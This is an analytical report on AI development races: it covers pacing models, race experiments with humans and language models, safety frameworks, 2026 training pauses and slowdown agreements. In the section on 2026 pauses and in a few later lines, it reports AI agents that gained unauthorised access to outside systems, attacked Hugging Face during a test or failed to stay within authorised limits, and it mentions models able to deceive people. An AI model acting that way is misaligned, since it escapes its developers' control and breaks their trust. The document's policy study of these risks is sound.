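Spending 0.06% of compute on capability research is almost a pause, and 69 months is a long time to maintain one. If a common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the best such rule would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe. Cutting the prize from 50% to 25% of the total would do about as much. Racing developers would then spend 8% of their compute on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49%.

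### Restraint, safety spending and open publication

One developer's restraint lowers the risk much less than a common rule would. If a developer alone cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three developers.

Even this modest response is not guaranteed. With three developers, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so a small cut has no effect on the rivals and only a large one slows them.

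Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. This conclusion assumes that developers choose one research share and keep it, so nobody can punish a breach. The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, by contrast, sustain pacing because they can punish breaches. Gan's result is a good reason to doubt a pledge that nobody can monitor, but a weaker reason to doubt one whose signatories would quickly notice a breach and respond.

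Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect. If every developer has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, racing developers put the other 75% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but leaves developers free to choose their speed.

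If every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, which ends the contest. The hazard externality also disappears. With three developers, each one's research contributes a third of the common progress and a third of the common hazard, so each developer strikes the same balance between earlier arrival and danger as a common rule would. Developers that want to maximise their own value then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

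This requires publication to be complete and immediate. If a developer publishes late, it has a head start until it does, and if it keeps some research private, it has a reason to speed that research up. Gan also leaves foreign rivals out of the model. They would see the findings too, so a country whose developers published everything could end the race at home while helping competitors abroad.

### Where the numbers come from

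Gan's inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates of how dangerous AI is or how fast any company will develop it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for regulation by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The 69 months and the 6% are the model's results and depend on those inputs.

In the same example, the probability of catastrophe is 40% if outside assessors estimate each developer's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses this figure to set how quickly safety knowledge grows, by treating the arrangement as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. If knowledge did not accumulate at all, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The most important question for anyone using these results is therefore whether extra months produce safety knowledge.

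The contest's importance also comes partly from the set-up. Gan assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their compute on capability research, then chooses the value of κ that makes this an equilibrium. Discounting and the hazard externality can explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points, so the contest must account for the rest. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the hazard externality matters more than the contest, which accounts for 69% of the reduction when removed first, 20% when removed second, and 44% on average.

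The calibration fails when the probability at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the hazard externality alone then push developers past the assumed 50%, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5% to 10%. Those answers are not specific to a takeoff at full speed, which is presumably more dangerous, but they are low enough that this failure could matter in practice.

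Gan's calibration also fails if takeoff takes less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so hurrying avoids more of it. With a nine-month takeoff, no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium, because a developer whose rivals spend 50% would do better either to stop almost completely or to race as fast as it can. If κ stays at its original value, the shorter takeoff does not ease the race, because all three developers put all the compute they do not spend on safety into capability research.

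### Why openness can help here and hurt in the 2013 model

Armstrong and colleagues find that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger tends to be. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. The results differ because the information arrives at different times in the two studies and allows different responses.

In the 2013 model, teams get the information before making their single decision, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut safety. They can't use the information to check what a rival is doing and respond.

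In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a developer can see during the race whether its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to systems that a developer has built but not yet deployed. Rivals see such a system only after a fixed lag, when the developer deploys it and starts to profit from it, so a developer that breaks a pacing arrangement can race unseen during the lag. With g = 0.5, a one-year lag gives it a lead equal to half a year of racing, which it keeps even if its rival then races too.

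The lag that developers can tolerate while pacing depends on the hazard. In the example with cutoffs of 5% and 15% and a discount rate of 15%, they can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about one year at a hazard of 6%, and almost six years at 10%. Above 15%, they can sustain it with any lag. Below 5%, they cannot sustain it however open they are. Openness therefore helps most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a developer, such as METR, could shorten the lag by tracking progress before deployment. But joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so openness does not guarantee pacing even when it makes pacing possible.

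In practice, disclosure is likely to reveal both who is ahead and who has just sped up. Knowing who is ahead may tempt a developer close behind to speed up, while knowing who has sped up deters cheating only if rivals are ready to respond. Armstrong and colleagues noticed part of this problem. They suggested that teams might keep their knowledge secret in some situations, but added in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

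More openness can also do harm in a model where rivals respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a developer that stops can never restart, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both developers may race until disaster strikes, because whichever stops first falls behind while the danger continues.

They then add doubt about whether the rival is the kind of developer that would ever stop. When trust is low, the developers always race until disaster. When it is high, two rational developers are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria, and faster detection can at first make things worse. Each developer has less to lose by waiting, so it prefers to see its rival stop first, and immediate stopping is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping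 first becomes safe enough again only when detection is faster still.

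## Evidence that competition reduces safety work

The models of racing and pacing assume that developers work out which choice serves them best and make it. People may not behave like that, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to play a small AI race for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

### Volunteers in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran a company in a race against one other participant's company. In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe step, which moved their company forward by 1.0, and an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, which gives an average of nine rounds. The company that went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied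 companies shared the prize.

The companies also earned a few points each round. Each earned 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe company earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

A winner that had taken unsafe steps could suffer a setback and lose all its points from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner that took three unsafe steps in nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing its points. A company that lost the race faced no risk of a setback and kept its points.

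The table shows what each participant could expect to earn if both always made the same choice, and how often participants chose unsafe steps after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Points if both are always safe | Points if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, two participants who raced throughout did far worse than two who were careful. But participants had a strong temptation to cheat. In a nine-round race against a rival who takes only safe steps, a single unsafe step turns a tie into a win. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that step adds only a 10% risk and raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

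Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected fewer unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rates were almost identical. They also expected people who accepted riskier gambles before the race to make more unsafe choices in it, but found no such link.

The researchers added the 10% group later. Its higher rate of unsafe choices is only just statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

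### Copying a rival and falling behind

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that participants seemed to copy their rivals. Among participants who had just taken a safe step, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were 1.8 times as high if the rival's step had been unsafe. That is the difference between a 50% chance of an unsafe choice and a chance of about 65%. But a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a ratio of only 1.3, just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore be a difference between pairs.

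The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After rounds in which both participants had made safe choices, each full step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, so participants who were behind were more likely to take risks. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis includes each participant's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't. After rounds in which the participant had made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to make another.

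The rules of the game may also explain why participants who were behind took risks. A participant who expected to lose had no reason to be careful, because unsafe steps paid more in every round and only winners could suffer a setback. AI development is different, because a developer in second place can also cause an accident.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 56% for the human participants.

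Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe steps almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This matches the equilibrium that Fernández Domingos and Han calculated for those two risk levels. People changed their behaviour much less. Their play was also more varied. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the human participants, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three of them.

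The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe steps 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 87% and 84%. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe steps 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal occurred because players that take many unsafe steps move faster and so tend to be in front. This also makes it hard to isolate the effect of falling behind in the human data.

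The models' instructions affected their choices far more than their position in the race did. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. The study is therefore better evidence about how prompts steer language models than about how competition affects safety.

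### From the game to companies

Neither experiment can show that competition reduces safety, because every player had a rival. To measure this effect, researchers would need a comparison group that developed the same technology alone or for a smaller prize.

The human experiment does suggest that people pay attention to what a rival has just done, even when they could lose their own winnings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers sustain a slowdown because each will race if the other does, and people who copy their rivals are already inclined to behave that way. People can copy restraint as well as haste, so a visible act of either might spread.

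But a company's decision differs from a 20-minute game with a bonus of at most £5. As Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, a company has many competitors, a reputation to protect and regulators to answer to. In the game, a setback also harms only the company that took the risk. Participants might have been more careful if an unsafe step could hurt strangers, or less careful if other people would have borne most of the loss. They also chose between buttons marked "safe" and "unsafe", while developers decide things like how many weeks to spend on testing, and reasonable people may disagree about how many are enough.

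### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the newer o3 model had only days. The sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

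*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. They were OpenAI staff or outside testers, so they were in a position to know how much time they had. The Future of Life Institute's *Where are the safety teams?* quotes one of them as saying, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

OpenAI disputed the conclusion. According to The Decoder, the company said automation had made testing more efficient. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) includes a reply from Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI defending the company's balance between speed and thoroughness.

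The two accounts are partly compatible. Automated tests can cover more in a day than people can, and a model that resembles its predecessor may need less testing than a fundamentally new one. A company that releases models more often will also spend less time testing each one, even if it does as much testing over a year. But automation doesn't explain why testers complained of too little time and too few resources. Settling the matter would require knowing how many dangerous behaviours the shorter tests missed, and none of these reports includes that number.

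Outsiders struggle to find out whether AI companies keep their safety promises, and apparently insiders do too. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that they could never really tell what the company had promised on safety or whether it had kept those promises.

The Future of Life Institute also criticised Google and Meta for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 without important safety details. The institute, a campaigning organisation, attributes all this to a race. That is plausible, but rapid technical change coincided with strong competition in those months, and there is no similar company without rivals for comparison.

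### Promises that depend on rivals

Company policies are more direct evidence because they sometimes include provisions for responding to competitors. When Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. Under the update, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

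The clause has four conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

The last condition is meant to prevent developers from undercutting each other step by step. It works if both follow the same rule, since two developers cannot each be more protective than the other. But it does little to constrain OpenAI if a rival has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then weaken its own a great deal and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk has a similar gap. Once one dangerous system is available, a second may seem to add little danger, and every later developer can make the same argument.

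OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives several reasons for the update besides competition, including that stronger models will need safeguards that take more planning and coordination. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, finds the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because it covers the risk that a misaligned model causes harm while OpenAI is using it internally. The same review calls the safeguards against misalignment inadequate and says that the framework is too vague to be much of a commitment. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about its legal obligations in May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to serious risks.

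Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, Semafor reported that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor described the purpose as avoiding a slowdown in development.

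This resembles the 2013 race model with public capabilities, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic's reasoning need not be selfish, because a developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals may think that pausing would give the lead to a less careful one. But several developers can each believe they are the most careful.

Anthropic could drop the pledge and still spend as much on safety as before, and version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports and public safety plans. But the policy change does affect the ability to stop. A pledge to pause is most useful when a rival is close, because the temptation to continue is strongest then, and the new version exempts this situation.

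### Pauses and delays in 2026

Later that year, several developers did slow down. During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training gained access to outside systems without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models. OpenAI said that the pause in training for deployment lasted two weeks and that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again.

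Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg said the same month that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown.

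These cases count against the strongest version of the racing argument, which is that competition forces a developer with close rivals to keep going. OpenAI and Anthropic both had close rivals, and both stopped some of their work. One possible explanation comes from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which an incident can convince developers that the hazard is high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

There is less evidence of restraint before anything has gone wrong. All the training pauses came after incidents, when carrying on could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or stricter rules. They were also short or partial. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra within days of restarting its largest training run, even though it had rated the model as a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI and Anthropic were also dealing with similar problems at about the same time, so neither faced a main competitor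 whose work was entirely undisturbed.

The best counterexample is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after finding a problem in its own tests. However, OpenAI made that decision after a summer of incidents, when its models were getting more public attention than usual, so it is unclear how it would have responded to the same test result a year earlier. Meta's delay may be a clearer example, but the evidence for it is the word of the company's chief executive, who had an interest in showing that companies could manage the risks by themselves.

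### When customers reward safety

Competition can also make safety profitable. If customers avoid products that embarrass or harm them, a company gains by being safer than its rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models when this happens and who pays for the work.

In the model, a single provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the travel agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider suffers no direct loss. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then negotiates fees with the firms, which can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

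Tsoy finds that each firm invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and lets it take business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the firm but only a transfer within the industry. The transfer rewards safety because the firm that has an accident also pays for it, whereas the similar transfer in Gan's prize contest rewards speed.

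How much extra the firms invest depends on how many there are and how similar their products are. Suppose that products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling safety training data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. Each firm then aims for about 15% more safety training data than would maximise industry profit if there are two firms, and about 53% more if there are five.

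In the same example, however, each of five firms aims for about 17% less safety training data than each of two firms would, because it sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. A more crowded market can therefore be less safe in absolute terms, even though competition makes firms invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated. The exception is when there are so many firms that the provider finds it worthwhile to do all the safety work itself.

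The provider's incentives are weaker because it benefits from safety only through the higher fees it can charge for safer models, and the firms keep part of the gain. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, and the firms also do some safety training. If quadrupling the provider's data only doubles its usefulness to the firms, the provider supplies about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. All the firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but each negotiates separately.

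Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly providers in this sense when they sell access to other businesses. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it cannot be used to determine whether competition between frontier developers would strengthen or weaken their incentives. It also assumes that accidents do not directly damage the provider's reputation, which is doubtful for companies that are often named in the news when their AI models go wrong.

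The model covers errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. These errors become rarer with more training data, and customers can notice them and blame a particular company. Customers reward safety much less reliably when a danger is rare, hard to see before a purchase, or likely to harm people who never bought the product. A business choosing a chatbot can compare how often two models insult its customers, but it can't easily tell which is more likely to deceive its developers, and perhaps has little reason to ask.

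## Agreements between AI developers to slow down

Where customers do not reward safety, developers could still agree to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such an agreement can last because each developer can detect and punish a breach. In a real agreement, developers would have to decide what they will limit, what triggers the limit, who checks compliance, how breaches are punished and when the limit ends.

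### What to limit, and when

Release is the easiest thing to limit because everyone can see when a product goes on sale. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. But a limit on release would not have prevented the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face during a test, and it would not stop developers from using unreleased models to build even stronger ones.

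A limit on the size of training runs would go further, although developers could still make progress through better methods and many small experiments. A limit on the share of compute that goes to capability research, as in Gan's model, would control the speed of development most directly. To enforce it, someone would have to inspect each developer's internal records and decide which experiments count as safety work. Setting the same share for every developer would also favour the one with the most chips.

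If a failed safety test triggers the limit, developers have to slow down only when there is evidence of danger. But this gives them a reason not to look very hard for danger, since finding it would stop their work. A limit that ends after a fixed period is easy to check, but the danger may outlast it. If the limit instead lasts until developers meet a safety standard, they need somebody they all trust to decide whether they have met it.

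### Four designs

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. One example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI kept the promise, the two teams would work together near the end of the race, when the temptation to cut safety is greatest. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to deserve help. And if two developers had made the same promise and were equally close to AGI, each could wait for the other to pull ahead before helping.

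Under the *windfall clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a developer commits in advance to donate a large part of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy. This would make winning the race less valuable instead of limiting its speed directly. In Gan's model, a smaller prize slows the race considerably. Signing costs little while such profits are remote, but a developer that earned them might be powerful enough to resist paying. The clause also would not reduce rewards other than money, such as political power.

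Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) come closer to a conditional slowdown in *Coordinated Pausing*. When a developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses some of its research and notifies the others, which pause related work. All of them resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
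- The developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- They all hire the same auditor and pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires them to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Under weaker versions of these agreements, the developer that tests most thoroughly is the most likely to have to stop, which gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly. A shared auditor partly solves this problem.

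Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposed the most recent of the four designs in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Like supervisors who work inside banks, these *embedded evaluators* would check whether the developer follows its own safety practices. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would too.

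*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law with five elements, two of which concern speed. Developers would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.

| | What it limits | Trigger | Who checks | If a developer breaks it | What ends it |
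|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 pledge | OpenAI's competing work | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | Loss of reputation | Case-by-case agreement |
| Windfall clause | Profits the developer keeps | Profits pass a set level | Auditors and courts | Lawsuit | Terms of the contract |
| Coordinated pausing | Research related to the danger | A model fails its tests | Developers, an auditor or the state | Public pressure, contract or law | Developers reach safety thresholds |
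| Amodei's plan, as of November | Use of new models to build successors | A developer trains a new frontier model | Embedded evaluators | The government could block unsafe models | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |

In Gan's model, delay helps only if safety researchers learn something in the meantime. Amodei thinks they now would. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way, so there was little to study. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is one executive's judgement, and nobody has measured how much a month of delay improves safety.

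Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" open letter, which urges the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Such tools would make any of these designs easier to enforce.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign.

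Each signatory agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team ensure the monitoring works. It also agreed to use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The companies will meet regularly to set standards. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they have no common auditor or testing method.

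Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord also places no limit on the speed of AI development, which fits Trump's earlier position. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and rejected a slowdown earlier in the month.

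In Gan's model, the accord leaves the race as fast as before because it has no speed limit, and turning its controls into law would not change this. If audits made safety research more productive, the developers would race faster in response, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the improvement in safety.

That conclusion depends on audits having no effect on speed. The signatories also agreed to fix any problems the audits uncover, and repairs take time. If a board committee refused to let training continue until engineers had fixed a fault, the accord would slow that developer. But a board worried about a rival may let training continue during the repairs.

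### What the signatories did next

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing what was redacted.

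Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, to protect their trade secrets. Some of Anthropic's other evaluators still need its permission to publish, and the company chooses who evaluates it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised. He also doubts that required risk reports would constrain a company determined to game them.

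Secrecy is a particular problem for a limit on speed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. Rivals would want those details before they slowed down themselves. An evaluator that rivals trusted could confirm, without publishing the figures, that a developer had stayed under the limit.

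Anthropic has also begun to slow itself down. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work. It has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that the company plans to move another 100 employees to alignment, security and safeguards. But the wait Amodei wants the law to impose is at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has imposed on itself, as one would expect of a developer that would go slower only if its rivals had to as well.

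Meanwhile, developers kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Anthropic has since put further frontier releases on hold. None of these releases broke the accord. They fit Gan's prediction, but two months is a short time, and the developers may have trained some of the models before they signed.

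### When a joint slowdown breaks competition law

Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. A promise between rivals to develop more slowly can look like a cartel. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. A joint limit on training runs resembles a restriction on output, but the developers could argue that it is a safety standard and that they still compete on price.

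Safety is a weaker defence under US antitrust law than it sounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. The argument that racing makes AI dangerous is close to the one that failed. Developers would have a better chance if they could show that their agreement helps competition, for example by giving customers a common test for dangers they can't see for themselves.

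European Union law addresses such agreements more directly, since Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists limits on "technical development" among its examples of prohibited agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers would be holding back a technology that might cause harm, rather than one that would have reduced it, but the case shows that an agreement can be illegal even if it does not involve prices.

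Article 101 exempts an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions, and does not eliminate competition. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, which gives some support to the claim that an agreement is necessary. Progress is harder to show because the agreement is meant to slow development. The developers would have to persuade the Commission that safer AI counts as progress even if it arrives later.

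In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield looked for ways to reconcile competition law with cooperation on AI. Gan later distinguished standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but warned that an antitrust exemption could still do harm. Under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standards work. But the Act generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, so it would help developers that build safety tests together more than developers that promise to do less research.

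Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give the companies a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. The president would first have to find that the agreement was needed for national defence. Congress could also impose the same limit on every developer, which would remove the need for an agreement between them. US law generally protects companies that lobby together for such a rule. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that the new Democratic majority in Congress makes a law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

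Without government help, it is legally safest for each developer to decide alone and hope that others follow. Anthropic's waiting period and its delay to training are both examples. A public offer to pause if a rival does is riskier, because the rival's acceptance could turn it into an agreement. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the regular meetings of the accord's signatories may raise antitrust concerns.

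### The objection that slowing down protects incumbents

Critics suspect the leading developers of wanting to shut out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued in response to Amodei's November essay that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out later entrants. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. Fudenberg and Koh name Doctorow and Horowitz among the critics who warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" to hold the country back.

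The critics have some reason to be suspicious. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing in September, and it listed on the Nasdaq in November. Investors would probably pay more for a leading developer if the law made it hard for rivals to catch up.

Supporters can reply that the rules would not apply to small companies. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework from Anthropic, places duties on frontier developers. According to BestHub, it would require outside tests only of developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a company trying to reach the frontier would take on the extra costs just as it began to threaten the leaders.

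Whether a slowdown favours the leaders also depends on which developers it binds. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a developer that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, so the leader gives up its advantage. Under a common rule, all developers slow down together and the leader stays ahead. The objection that a slowdown favours incumbents is therefore much stronger against a common rule, which also reduces the danger most in Gan's model.

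An agreement could both protect incumbents and make AI safer. In most of the cases Gan calculates, developers race harder when there are more of them, so keeping newcomers out could reduce the danger while raising the leaders' profits. The critics could then be right about who benefits but wrong that the danger is a pretext. Anthropic's six-week delay is unlikely to be an attempt to exclude anyone, since it slows Anthropic and leaves its rivals free to continue. A law that binds those rivals deserves more suspicion, and it would be easier to defend if people with no stake in the leading developers set the thresholds and chose the evaluators.

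## How rivalry between states affects alignment

A US law could slow every American developer but would not bind Chinese ones. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if US companies slow down by more than their lead. On this view, the size of a state's lead limits how cautious it can be.

### The security dilemma

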